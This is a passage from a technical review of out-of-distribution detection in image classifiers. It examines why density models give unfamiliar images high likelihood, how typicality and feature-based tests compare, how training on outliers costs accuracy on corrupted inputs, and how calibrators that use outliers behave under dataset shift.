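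Several methods that use no extra data did better than outlier exposure on far outliers. One of them, LogitNorm, limits the size of the logits during training and reached 0.967 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-200, outlier exposure detected far outliers less well than an ordinary network's confidence did. Zhang and colleagues did not test any outlier-trained method on the full 1,000-class ImageNet, because training outliers that do not overlap with the test outliers are hard to find.

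## Tests of whether low density identifies unfamiliar inputs

Methods that tie uncertainty to density rely on unfamiliar inputs having low density. If an image of a house number has a higher density than the training photographs, these methods make the classifier more certain about it. Glow almost always assigned house numbers a higher density than photographs, and JEM ranked the two correctly only somewhat more often than chance. Researchers disagree about whether such failures come from poor density models or from using density to identify unfamiliar inputs at all.

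### Models that give unfamiliar images higher density

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained density models on one set of images and measured the density the models assigned to a different set of images of the same size. Their main model was a small version of Glow, a normalising flow. It uses a series of reversible steps to turn an image into a vector that should look like a draw from a standard normal distribution. Because every step is reversible, the model can compute the image's density exactly.

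The table gives the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log of the density, divided by the number of pixel values. Lower figures mean higher density.

| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |

For CIFAR-10, the gap is 1.075 bits for each of 3,072 pixel values, or about 3,300 bits per image. On average, the density of a house-number image was higher by a factor of roughly 2 to the power 3,300. The whole distribution of house-number densities had shifted upwards, so the gap was not due to a few odd images.

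A Glow trained on celebrity faces also gave house numbers higher density than faces, and one trained on ImageNet gave house numbers and both CIFAR datasets higher density than ImageNet images. A Glow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher density than house numbers. Two other kinds of density model, a PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, failed in the same way as Glow. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glows made almost no difference, and the gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Images of a single colour had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model.

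### Why simple images can have high density

Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that the house-number images "sit inside" CIFAR-10, meaning that their pixel values have a similar average but vary less. In one colour channel, their variance was about 80% of that of the CIFAR-10 images.

A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions can assign higher density to data from a different distribution than to its own draws. Its log-density falls by half the squared distance from the centre. That squared distance averages 3,072 for its own draws and about 2,458 for data with the same centre but 80% of the variance, so the log-density of those data is about 307 higher on average.

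The researchers derived a similar result for a restricted version of Glow. Their derivation, which relies on an approximation around the average image, predicts higher density for house numbers whatever the model's parameters. They also tested the idea directly by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which raised the density of both CIFAR-10 images and house numbers.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) also links the failure to images that are "simpler" than the training data. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, restate its more general account. If P is the distribution of familiar inputs, Q that of unfamiliar ones and M the model, then

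average log-density on P − average log-density on Q = KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

KL measures how badly the model fits a distribution, and is zero for a perfect fit. H is the entropy of the inputs, which is higher when they are more spread out. Suppose P is a standard normal distribution, Q is a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the model fits P perfectly. The right side is then 1.81 − 0 − 2.30, or about −0.5, so the unfamiliar inputs have higher average density even though the model has no errors.

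Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding random noise to images of house numbers. Without noise, a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 ranked nearly all of these images as more familiar than the CIFAR-10 images. Once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, or roughly 2.5 of the 256 brightness levels, the ranking almost completely reversed and the AUROC approached 1. The noisy images still showed house numbers, so fine texture had determined the ranking.

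Other researchers blame estimation error. If house numbers could never occur among the CIFAR-10 images, a perfect model would give them zero density, and any higher value would be an estimation error. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, reply that adding even slight Gaussian noise makes the two distributions overlap. This reply is weak on its own, because the overlap could be so small that a perfect model would still give house numbers extremely low density, but their main argument does not depend on it.

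### Energy-based models trained in three ways

A flow has to keep every detail of an image, because each step must be reversible. An energy-based model can discard details, so it might concentrate on what an image shows. Elflein, Charpentier and colleagues (2021), in *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models*, tested whether this helps, using three training methods:

- contrastive divergence, which generates negative samples by Langevin sampling, as JEM does
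- sliced score matching, which fits the slope of the log-density and needs no samples
- VERA, which trains a second network to generate the negative samples

They compared these with a flow and with the energy of an ordinary classifier. The familiar data were CIFAR-10, FashionMNIST and the tabular datasets Segment and Sensorless. Ten tests used natural unfamiliar data, such as other image sets or classes left out of the tabular training data. Ten more used artificial inputs, such as noise, constant values and images whose pixels had not been rescaled.

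The measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. With equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, random guessing scores about 50. The worst possible score is about 30.7, which occurs when every unfamiliar input ranks as more familiar than every familiar one.

Elflein and colleagues report that contrastive divergence improved on the classifier's energy by an average of 62.9%, VERA by 55.0% and sliced score matching by 36.4%. Compared with the flow, the average changes were 11.9%, 4.3% and −4.3%, respectively. However, the flow has the highest plain average of the 20 scores in the appendix (78.0), followed by contrastive divergence (74.8), VERA (72.1), sliced score matching (62.0) and the classifier's energy (47.4). Some results also varied greatly between runs, such as contrastive divergence's score of 60.7 on house numbers, which had a standard deviation of 24.6.

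The researchers conclude that energy-based models have no consistent advantage. They hypothesize that these models, like flows, learn local pixel patterns common to all natural images and miss the semantic features that distinguish one kind of object from another. To test this, they smoothed random noise by different amounts. The FashionMNIST model trained without labels assigned higher density to smoother noise, but a model trained with labels did not.

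Fitting a density can still correct a preference for simple inputs. *NAE, Statistically* (Das, Ostertag-Henning and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input and then reconstructs it, and its reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. One trained on jets from top quarks had an AUROC of 0.39 for detecting a simpler kind of jet, because simple jets are easy to reconstruct.

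They then treated the reconstruction error as an energy and continued training with negative samples, which raised the AUROC to 0.81. In a two-dimensional example with a known density, the learned log-density had a correlation of 0.979 with the true one. So some reversed rankings come from scores that never represented a density. For the jets, however, they needed labelled examples of both kinds to set the scale of the energy.

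### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh's main argument is that stretching or squeezing the coordinates changes the density, even for a perfect model, because density is probability per unit of length, area or volume.

Suppose x follows a standard normal distribution. Its density is 0.399 at 0 and 0.00013 at 4, about 3,000 times lower. Now describe the same value by z = Φ(x), the probability that a random draw is below x. The value 0 becomes 0.5, and 4 becomes 0.99997. The density in the new coordinate is the old density divided by the slope of Φ, and that slope is the old density itself:

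density of z = p(x) / Φ′(x) = p(x) / p(x) = 1

Every point now has the same density, including 4. Values above 4 are still rare, at about one draw in 31,600, but the mapping shrinks the interval from 3.9 to 4.1 to a width of about 0.00003, which exactly offsets its low probability. A density threshold can reject 4 in the first coordinate but cannot single it out in the second, although both coordinates contain the same information.

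The same construction works in many dimensions by transforming one coordinate at a time. Le Lan and Dinh also prove the stronger result that, for almost any ranking of the inputs, there are coordinates in which density produces that ranking. The choice of coordinates can still change the ranking when the transformed data must follow a fixed distribution, as in flows, because in two or more dimensions a reversible mapping can exchange the densities of any two points and leave the overall distribution unchanged.

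The proofs do not show that density must fail in ordinary pixel coordinates, which are not chosen to mislead a detector. But pixel values depend on camera settings, image processing and resizing, and nobody set these to make density correspond to how familiar an image is.

Le Lan and Dinh give an example with the colours of individual pixels. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, spread over a cube of colours with sides of 10 units. About one in 1,000 is white, and these fall within a cube with sides of 1 unit. The two groups have the same density, about 0.001, so a density threshold cannot reject the white pixels without also rejecting the black ones. It rejects a particular dark grey instead. This is partly reasonable, because the dark grey pixels are rarer than the white ones, but a person would pick out the white pixels first. (The printed formula makes white pixels about a million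 times rarer than one in 1,000, which contradicts the densities in the paper.)

The ratio of the training density to a background density avoids this problem because changing the coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels. Training with outliers estimates such a ratio, and the choice of outliers determines the background. Using density alone also implies a background, which Bitterwolf and colleagues identified as uniform. That background is uniform in whatever coordinates the data happen to have.

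### The densest point is not typical

A normal distribution in many dimensions is densest at its centre, but its samples lie far from there. For a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the density at the centre is about 10^667 times the density at a distance of 55.4, the square root of 3,072. Yet nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre. If the centre is a plain grey image, samples will almost never look like it.

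Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggest that this explains the earlier failures. Glow's samples after training on CIFAR-10 never looked like house numbers, despite the high density of house numbers. The researchers therefore reject inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those whose density is unusually low. Their score is

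| −log p(x) − H |

where H is the average of −log p over the training data. For the standard normal distribution, it equals half the difference between 3,072 and the squared distance from the centre, ignoring the sign. It is 1,536 at the centre, whereas the quantity inside the bars has a standard deviation of only 39 across ordinary samples. Park and Blei's detection score for density layers, which squares the deviation from the average energy, works on the same principle.

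The test averages −log p over a batch of inputs to reduce random variation, then compares the average with H. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it rejected 42% of batches of two house-number images and every batch of ten, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. But a classifier usually has to judge one image at a time.

Larger batches didn't help when familiar and unfamiliar images had similar densities. Even with 150 images per batch, the test rejected only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches. For a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the CIFAR images were on average closer to H than new faces were, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR images and keep the faces.

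Kim and Yoon's 2026 comparison shows how the test performs on single images. The table gives AUROC for one flow architecture, ResFlow. The last column is for a method that replaces the flow with a network already trained on ImageNet and measures how similar an image's features are to those of the closest familiar image.

| Familiar / unfamiliar images | Density | Typicality | Similarity of features |
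|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | 0.026 | 0.887 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 / celebrity faces | 0.635 | 0.363 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.945 |
| Celebrity faces / CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.608 | 1.000 |

Testing for typicality corrects the best-known failure but worsens results on two of the other dataset pairs. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, images of faces tend to have densities closer to the CIFAR-10 average than CIFAR-10 images do. The test therefore detects unusual densities rather than unusual content. It also depends on the choice of coordinates, since every input is typical in coordinates where the density is the same everywhere.

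Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, use more than the density a flow assigns to an image. Their flow maps each image to a vector of 3,072 numbers that should behave like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. One statistic measures how well the numbers fit that distribution, and another measures correlations between them. An image counts as unfamiliar if either statistic is extreme compared with its values on familiar images. This can happen even when the vector's length, and therefore its density under the normal distribution, is ordinary.

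Bomatter and colleagues report that this consistently beats density and typicality, but Le Lan and Dinh's second proof still applies. Many reversible mappings turn the same data into the same normal distribution, and they can send a given unfamiliar image to different vectors, some of which look ordinary. Success therefore depends on which mapping the flow learns. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also argues that density and typicality scores reduce too much information to one or a few numbers, but its own method judges batches rather than single images.

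How test images are prepared can matter as much as the detection method. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier detector whose AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 from celebrity faces was 0.999 when the researchers enlarged the smaller images and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Enlarging had made the CIFAR-10 images blurry, so the detector could distinguish them by their blur.

### Labels and learned features

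If pixels are a poor representation for judging familiarity, density might track familiarity more closely in a better one. Elflein and colleagues tried two ways of using labels to get a better representation. One adds a classification loss during training, as in JEM. The other trains a classifier, then fits the energy-based model to its features. The table shows their average scores over the natural unfamiliar images, five sets for CIFAR-10 and three for FashionMNIST.

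| Familiar images | Training method | Images, no labels | Images, with labels | Classifier features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Contrastive divergence | 57.1 | 48.9 | 84.1 |
| | Sliced score matching | 51.8 | 55.7 | 79.4 |
| | VERA | 56.2 | 56.1 | 78.7 |
| FashionMNIST | Contrastive divergence | 53.0 | 91.8 | 90.5 |
| | Sliced score matching | 61.4 | 92.6 | 96.6 |
| | VERA | 74.0 | 98.8 | 84.6 |

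Adding labels helped greatly on FashionMNIST but hardly at all on CIFAR-10, a difference that the reported average gain of 29.6% on natural data does not show. Knopov's replication of JEM found a similarly weak result for CIFAR-10 and house numbers. Using classifier features helped on both FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. These scores may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers selected models using separate images from two of the unfamiliar sets for each dataset.

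Adding labels reduced the scores on artificial inputs by 11.7% on average. When the classification loss had too much weight, density rose with distance from the training data. Elflein largely solved this problem by constraining the last-layer weights to be negative, which makes energy rise, and so density fall, far from the data. For sliced score matching on CIFAR-10, training with labels gave an artificial-input score 27.9% lower than training without them, but 48.3% higher once the constraint was added. The gain on natural images also rose, from 7.3% to 41.0%. Behaviour far from the data can't explain that increase, and Elflein suggests that the constraint also acts as a regulariser.

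Classifier features caused a different failure by making images far outside the normal pixel range look more familiar than any real CIFAR-10 image. With contrastive divergence, the score for detecting house numbers whose pixels had not been rescaled fell from 58.4 to 30.7, the lowest possible score.

Features can also improve without labels. Elflein and colleagues added bottlenecks that cut the number of channels to a fifth after each block of the network, forcing it to discard information. Scores on natural images improved for all three training methods, by 15% to 20% on CIFAR-10 and by 2% to 68% on FashionMNIST. The improvement depends on the network keeping the information that distinguishes the unfamiliar images, which a bottleneck doesn't guarantee.

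Labels and features help by changing which differences between inputs affect the density, but density over features still can't flag a truck as unfamiliar if it has the same features as a cat.

Tabular data often comes in coordinates better suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs by density, because people chose what each column measures. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, used the density from a normalizing flow to detect anomalies in 47 tabular datasets. The flow had the highest average AUROC of 14 methods, at 0.858, and the next best had 0.836. They attribute this to tables having fewer dimensions than images and weaker correlations between features. However, they do not count a reversed ranking, where anomalies get higher density than normal data, as a failure if most other methods also do badly.

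The same flow was also competitive on image and text features. It scored 0.953 on CIFAR-10 features, but only 0.584 on house-number features, and it did no better than guessing on film-review features (0.501).

Good features may make the density model almost unnecessary. In Kim and Yoon's table, feature similarity identifies unfamiliar inputs better than the flow's density does on every pair of datasets. Their method adds more noise to an image the less its features resemble familiar ones, then uses the flow's density. Replacing the image entirely with noise of the same kind still gave an AUROC of 0.994 for CIFAR-10 and house numbers. The flow's only information about the image was then the noise level, which was determined by the features.

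A density model that fits features more closely doesn't necessarily detect unfamiliar inputs better. When Li and colleagues worsened a Gaussian model's fit to ImageNet features by moving its covariance towards the identity matrix, detection improved steadily.

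## Tests on altered inputs that the classifier should still recognise

A photograph of a cat taken through a dirty window is improbable under a training set of clear photographs, but it still shows a cat. A loss that makes a classifier less certain about improbable inputs may therefore make it less certain of correct answers.

Low density alone is not a reason to lower confidence. Suppose a network is right 80% of the time on clear pictures to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. If it is also right 80% of the time on blurred pictures to which it gives 0.8, that confidence needs no correction, however rare blurred pictures were in training. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove more generally that calibration carries over to altered inputs exactly when, among inputs with the same predicted probabilities, the average true probability of each class stays the same.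 Real networks often fail this condition, as happened with the satellite pictures under simulated cloud.

A classifier should reject some altered inputs, since enough blur would make a photo of a cat unrecognisable. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) describes covariate shifts as a continuum from harmless corruption to damage that makes the task impossible, with no agreed boundary between the two.

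### A lower bound on cross-entropy

In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Zhang and colleagues prove that detecting unfamiliar inputs can conflict with recognising altered ones. Let P be the distribution of altered familiar inputs, such as noisy pictures of cats, and Q the distribution of unfamiliar inputs, such as trucks. For a classifier with K classes,

cross-entropy on P ≥ C − √2 × average over Q of √(L − log K) − 2d(P, Q)

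L is the outlier-exposure penalty on one unfamiliar input. It is lowest, at log K, when the classifier gives all K classes equal probability, so L − log K measures how far the prediction is from uniform.

The last term, d(P, Q), measures how much more two classifiers of the kind being trained can disagree on P than on Q. Their disagreement on a distribution is the average difference between their class probabilities over it. d(P, Q) is the largest value, over all possible pairs, of the disagreement on P minus the disagreement on Q, and it cannot exceed 1.

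If the penalty is small, predictions on trucks are close to an even split. If d is also small, predictions on noisy cats must be close to an even split. An even split is far from the correct answer, "cat", so the cross-entropy on noisy cats cannot be low.

C contains everything that does not depend on the trained network. If each altered image has one correct label, and some classifier of the same kind gives every class equal probability on every input, the terms in the proof add up to C = 1 − 2/K, where K is the number of classes. C is therefore 0.8 for ten classes and 0 for two.

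Cross-entropy is never negative, so the bound is informative only when its right side is positive. With two classes, the right side is never positive. With ten, the bound is uninformative whenever d is 0.4 or more, whatever the network predicts. Even when d is 0, the bound is uninformative for a network that gives every truck a confidence of 0.47 and splits the remaining probability equally among the other classes.

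For flexible networks, d is probably large. It is close to 1 if two possible classifiers agree on every truck but give different, confident answers for noisy cats. Such a pair is easy to build with a good detector, by making the classifiers give the same outputs on inputs the detector rejects and different outputs on the rest. The bound is therefore weakest when altered and unfamiliar inputs are easiest to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues defend assuming that d is small by pointing out that some unfamiliar images closely resemble familiar ones and are the hardest to detect. However, d depends on averages over whole distributions, so a few lookalikes do not make it small.

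The bound also limits cross-entropy, not accuracy. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11 on every noisy image, and each of the other classes about 0.099. Its cross-entropy is 2.21, close to the 2.30 of an even split, but it classifies every image correctly. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether outlier training reduces accuracy.

### Accuracy under slight noise

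Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of training with outliers and tested each network on familiar images with slight random noise. They included outlier exposure, energy fine-tuning, and a Bayesian method in which the network outputs a Dirichlet distribution and is trained to make it flat on outliers. Their own method, decoupled uncertainty learning, is in the last row of the table. Each cell gives the accuracy on noisy familiar images, followed by FPR95 on unfamiliar ones.

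| Training | CIFAR-10, ImageNet-RC outliers | CIFAR-10, TIN-597 outliers | CIFAR-100, ImageNet-RC outliers | ImageNet-200, other ImageNet classes as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, scored by confidence | 87.4% / 42.0% | 87.4% / 42.0% | 56.0% / 74.6% | 74.8% / 58.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.6% / 6.6% | 80.5% / 11.6% | 45.5% / 22.3% | 74.8% / 53.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning | 79.0% / 3.6% | 83.7% / 19.4% | 48.1% / 13.5% | 73.3% / 59.7% |
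| Flat Dirichlet on outliers | 85.5% / 4.3% | 79.2% / 17.3% | 50.1% / 18.4% | 74.4% / 63.8% |
| Decoupled uncertainty learning | 88.0% / 5.9% | 87.9% / 6.9% | 56.3% / 12.5% | 75.6% / 49.1% |

In the first column, outlier exposure lowered accuracy on noisy images by almost 15 points, and energy fine-tuning lowered it by about 8. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images stayed between 95.7% and 96.1% for all five networks, so an ordinary test set would not have revealed these drops.

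The exact size of the accuracy loss is uncertain. Accuracy after outlier exposure had a standard deviation of 3.9 points over five runs. In a separate experiment that varied the penalty's weight, the weight used in the table raised the error on noisy images by only 9 points.

That experiment also suggests that a weak penalty can improve out-of-distribution detection with little added error on noisy images. With a weight of 0.001, energy fine-tuning cut FPR95 from 20.6% to 13.5% and raised the error on noisy images by 0.8 points. The usual weight of 0.1 cut FPR95 to 6.1% but raised the error by 14.8 points.

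The choice of outliers probably exaggerates the losses in the first column. ImageNet-RC contains shrunken images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which include cats, trucks, airliners and many breeds of dog. Using it with CIFAR-10 trains the network to be uncertain about some of the classes it should recognise. With TIN-597, a smaller selection of classes, outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning lost about half as much accuracy. But the Dirichlet method lost more, so overlapping classes can't explain all of the losses.

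On ImageNet-200, where the outliers were the other 800 ImageNet classes, no method lost more than 1.5 points, but the methods also did little to improve detection. Energy fine-tuning had an FPR95 of 59.7%, worse than the 51.9% that the energy score achieved without fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy after energy fine-tuning to flatter predictions, since raising an outlier's energy tends to raise the entropy of its prediction. They measured the average prediction entropy on altered images before and after fine-tuning. The last column below gives the corresponding accuracies on noisy images.

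| Familiar data | Outliers | Predictive entropy | Accuracy on noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-RC | 0.11 → 1.05 | 87.4% → 79.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 0.11 → 0.14 | 87.4% → 83.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | 0.92 → 3.39 | 56.0% → 48.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 0.92 → 1.15 | 56.0% → 50.0% |

Entropy rose in every case, but the size of the rise was a poor predictor of the loss of accuracy. With TIN-597, the CIFAR-10 network's entropy barely rose, but its accuracy still fell by almost 4 points.

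### Which alterations cause the errors

Zhang and colleagues also tested the networks on a standard set of 15 corruptions. The error rates varied widely between types of corruption, which the averages don't show. These are some of the error rates for CIFAR-10.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Outlier exposure, ImageNet-RC | Energy, ImageNet-RC | Outlier exposure, TIN-597 | Energy, TIN-597 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
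| Glass blur | 42.4% | 82.0% | 73.9% | 52.0% | 47.3% |
| Impulse noise | 44.1% | 70.9% | 73.0% | 56.5% | 52.9% |
| JPEG compression | 18.6% | 21.4% | 22.7% | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Brightness | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.6% | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Contrast | 18.2% | 17.0% | 15.1% | 16.4% | 19.8% |
| Average of all 15 | 23.6% | 32.4% | 31.7% | 30.0% | 29.6% |

With ImageNet-RC as the outliers, energy fine-tuning made the error much higher on glass-blurred images but only slightly higher on JPEG-compressed ones. When TIN-597 supplied the outliers, the error rose most on compressed images. The choice of outliers also mattered for compression on CIFAR-100, where fine-tuning raised the error on compressed images from 44.9% to 73.3% with TIN-597 but only to 49.3% with ImageNet-RC.

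This pattern likely arose because each network learned some trace of how its outliers had been stored or resized, and then treated familiar images with a similar trace as outliers. A general increase in caution would not produce it. Bitterwolf and colleagues' results with OpenImages support this explanation, because those networks also seemed to recognise an image's source rather than its content.

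### Raising unfamiliarity without flattening the prediction

Decoupled uncertainty learning keeps two kinds of uncertainty apart. The network outputs a Dirichlet distribution over the class probabilities. Its spread represents unfamiliarity, and the entropy of its average represents the overall uncertainty of the prediction. Fine-tuning adds two terms to the cross-entropy:

- a penalty on each outlier until the spread of its distribution has grown by a set margin
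- a penalty on any change in the outlier's average class probabilities

For example, a classifier might initially give an image of a truck Dirichlet values of 960, 20 and 20 for cat, dog and rabbit. Dividing each value by 10 gives 96, 2 and 2. The distribution is now more spread out, but "cat" still has an average probability of 0.96. If the values are exponentials of logits, the division lowers every logit equally, as described earlier, and raises the energy by 2.3.

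The method therefore avoids the conflict by giving up one of the aims of a density-aware loss. A separate score marks the truck as unfamiliar, but the classifier is as certain as before that it is a cat. Anyone who uses only the class probabilities gets no warning.

On CIFAR-10, the method lost no accuracy on noisy images and reached an FPR95 of about 6%. Part of this could come from its lower learning rate, which was a twentieth of the one used for energy fine-tuning and outlier exposure. Zhang and colleagues also provide a better control by adding the second penalty to those two methods, with ImageNet-RC as the outliers.

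| Method | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy fine-tuning | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| Energy fine-tuning, class probabilities held fixed | 87.5% | 6.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| Outlier exposure, class probabilities held fixed | 87.4% | 29.6% |

Energy fine-tuning kept most of its detection ability, because energy can rise without any change in the class probabilities. Outlier exposure lost most of its ability, because it works by changing them. (The paper's text states that the added term could not substantially improve the accuracy of outlier exposure. Its own results show a gain of almost 15 points, with the cost falling on detection.)

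Classifying an altered image correctly is only useful if the detector accepts the image. In the decoupled network, the spread of the Dirichlet distribution also grew steadily as the researchers added noise to familiar images. FPR95 uses a threshold set on clean images, so it does not measure how many noisy cat images the detector would reject along with the truck images. Full-spectrum tests measure this directly because they count altered images as familiar.

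### Outlier exposure and photographs from other collections

Li and colleagues found a similar loss of accuracy in networks exposed to outliers throughout training. They trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure to TIN-597, three times each. They then tested the networks on images altered by the 15 corruptions and on photographs of the same kinds of objects from two other collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by more than 10 points across these tests, and it also lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images.

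They attribute the loss to training the network to be uncertain about a wide range of images. The results on two of the tests may have a narrower explanation. STL-10 and much of CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, as does TIN-597, so a network that has learned to associate the look of shrunken ImageNet photographs with outliers would do badly on those images.

The benefit for detection also depended on the outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection of most of the unfamiliar image sets but not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs in TIN-597.

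### Uncertainty about the label and unfamiliarity

Li and colleagues attribute these failures to a wider mistake, which is using a classifier's uncertainty to detect OOD inputs. That uncertainty reflects doubt about which known class is correct, whereas OOD detection requires the probability that an input came from a different distribution. In their experiments, classifiers were uncertain about some in-distribution inputs and confident about some OOD inputs.

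A classifier can be uncertain about familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is right. Networks trained on ImageNet were much less certain about these photographs than about others, and uncertainty scores separated the multi-object photographs from pictures of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

A classifier can be confident on unfamiliar inputs. When a small network was trained to separate cars from trucks, it labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. In a similar test, a network was trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks, and its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats. Distances between features therefore detected the dogs barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537.

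In one language example, Li and colleagues tested a network trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another on SNLI, where the sentences come from image captions. The detectors accepted about 95% of the new sentences, which Li and colleagues count as a failure. But SNLI has the same task and the same three labels as the training data, so a classifier that generalises well should accept most of them. A detector that flagged every caption would be rejecting inputs the classifier should still recognise, like the cat behind the dirty window.

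Li and colleagues make this point elsewhere in the paper. Designers build image networks so that moving an object within the frame hardly affects the prediction, and using the same prediction to detect such changes works against that design. They therefore recommend deciding in advance whether a system should cope with a given change or report it.

Adding an "unknown" class is the most natural fix, in their view, but it works only if the training outliers resemble the ones that appear later. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "unknown". The network put bottles and cans in the "unknown" class, but it did not reliably put hamsters and mice there, which are closer to porcupines.

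### Why a density does not settle the matter

Li and colleagues also object to generative models because they estimate only an input's density under the training data. Detection depends on the ratio of that density to the input's density under unfamiliar data, which training on outliers estimates.

They illustrate this with familiar inputs drawn from a normal distribution centred at 0 and unfamiliar ones from a normal distribution centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density model centred at 0 fits the familiar data perfectly, and ranking inputs by its density gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the model's centre towards minus infinity ruins the fit but raises the AUROC to 0.921, because the density then falls as the input increases.

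The example shows that the best density model need not be the best detector of particular outliers. It is a weaker argument against using density for detection when nobody knows where the outliers will be. If the outliers were centred at −2, the badly fitting model's AUROC would fall to 0.079, while the perfect model's would still be 0.855.

Another of their examples, which bears more directly on altered inputs, is a training set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat, where cats and dogs are equally common. A model of individual breeds gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so every dog looks less familiar than any cat. A model that only distinguished cats from dogs would give cats and dogs the same probability. The density should therefore ignore details that do not matter for the task, which may include blur. But the training images do not determine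 which details matter, because that depends on what the user wants to detect.

Better image generators can still fail to detect unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, using its error in removing noise to score how unfamiliar each image was. It detected new plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on textures, which it could often reconstruct accurately without having trained on them.

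### Calibrators that use outliers after training

Outliers can also be useful after training. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks with realistic shifts. In the medical tasks, for example, the new images came from different scanners or hospitals. The researchers then compared calibrators, which adjust a finished network's probabilities.

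Some calibrators were fitted only on familiar images, while others were also fitted on pictures of textures. The texture pictures were unrelated to any of the tasks, and there were about a tenth as many of them as familiar images.

1. Give every texture a target of equal probability for all classes, as in outlier exposure.
2. Combine the textures with the labelled familiar images.
3. Choose the single temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on the combined set.

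For individual networks, the calibrators that used textures had the lowest calibration error on shifted images across all the datasets. It made no clear difference whether the textures were similar to the task's images, as with ordinary photographs, or unlike them, as with mammograms.

Kim and Kwon used outliers for their energy-based temperatures but not for the ordinary temperature, which left unclear whether the advantage came from the method or the extra data. When Roschewitz and colleagues used the same textures for both, they found no significant difference between the calibrators. A single temperature did at least as well as one that varied with each image's energy, so most of the earlier advantage probably came from the extra data.

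Textures can help without any information about density. Suppose a three-class network gives the same logits, with one class ahead and the other two equal, to ten familiar images and one texture, and is right on nine of the familiar images. The best temperature for the ten familiar images alone gives a confidence of 0.90. The texture's target for the top class is only one third, so including it lowers the best confidence to (9 + 1/3)/11, or about 0.85.

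A classifier might average 90% confidence on both familiar images and images from a new scanner, but be 90% accurate on the first and only 80% accurate on the second. Lowering its average confidence to 85% on both shrinks the gap between confidence and accuracy from 10 points to 5 on the new scanner's images, but widens it from 0 to 5 on familiar ones. Roschewitz and colleagues observed this trade-off on several datasets, where the calibrators that did best on shifted data were sometimes substantially worse on familiar images.

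The results for ensembles fit the same explanation. Averaging the predictions of several networks already lowers confidence, so lowering it further can make the ensemble underconfident. Using textures often made ensembles worse calibrated on shifted images, and even more so on familiar ones. Fitting each network's temperature on familiar images alone and then averaging the predictions worked best.

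They also tested a calibrator that does use a form of density, setting each image's temperature partly by how far its features are from those of its nearest training examples. Using this distance improved calibration substantially on mammograms, made some calibrators worse on tissue slides from new hospitals, and had little effect on chest X-rays and two sets of natural photographs. Density information did not reliably improve calibration beyond what simpler methods achieved.

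### Whether the findings conflict

Outliers reduced accuracy in the studies by Zhang and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, which changed the network's weights. They improved calibration in the study by Roschewitz and colleagues, which rescaled the network's outputs. These results are compatible because the studies changed different parts of the classifier and measured different properties.

Rescaling by a temperature cannot lower accuracy, because dividing all of an image's logits by the same positive number doesn't change which class ranks first, even if that number varies from image to image. One of the calibrators that Roschewitz and colleagues tested could reorder the classes, and it tended to lower accuracy.

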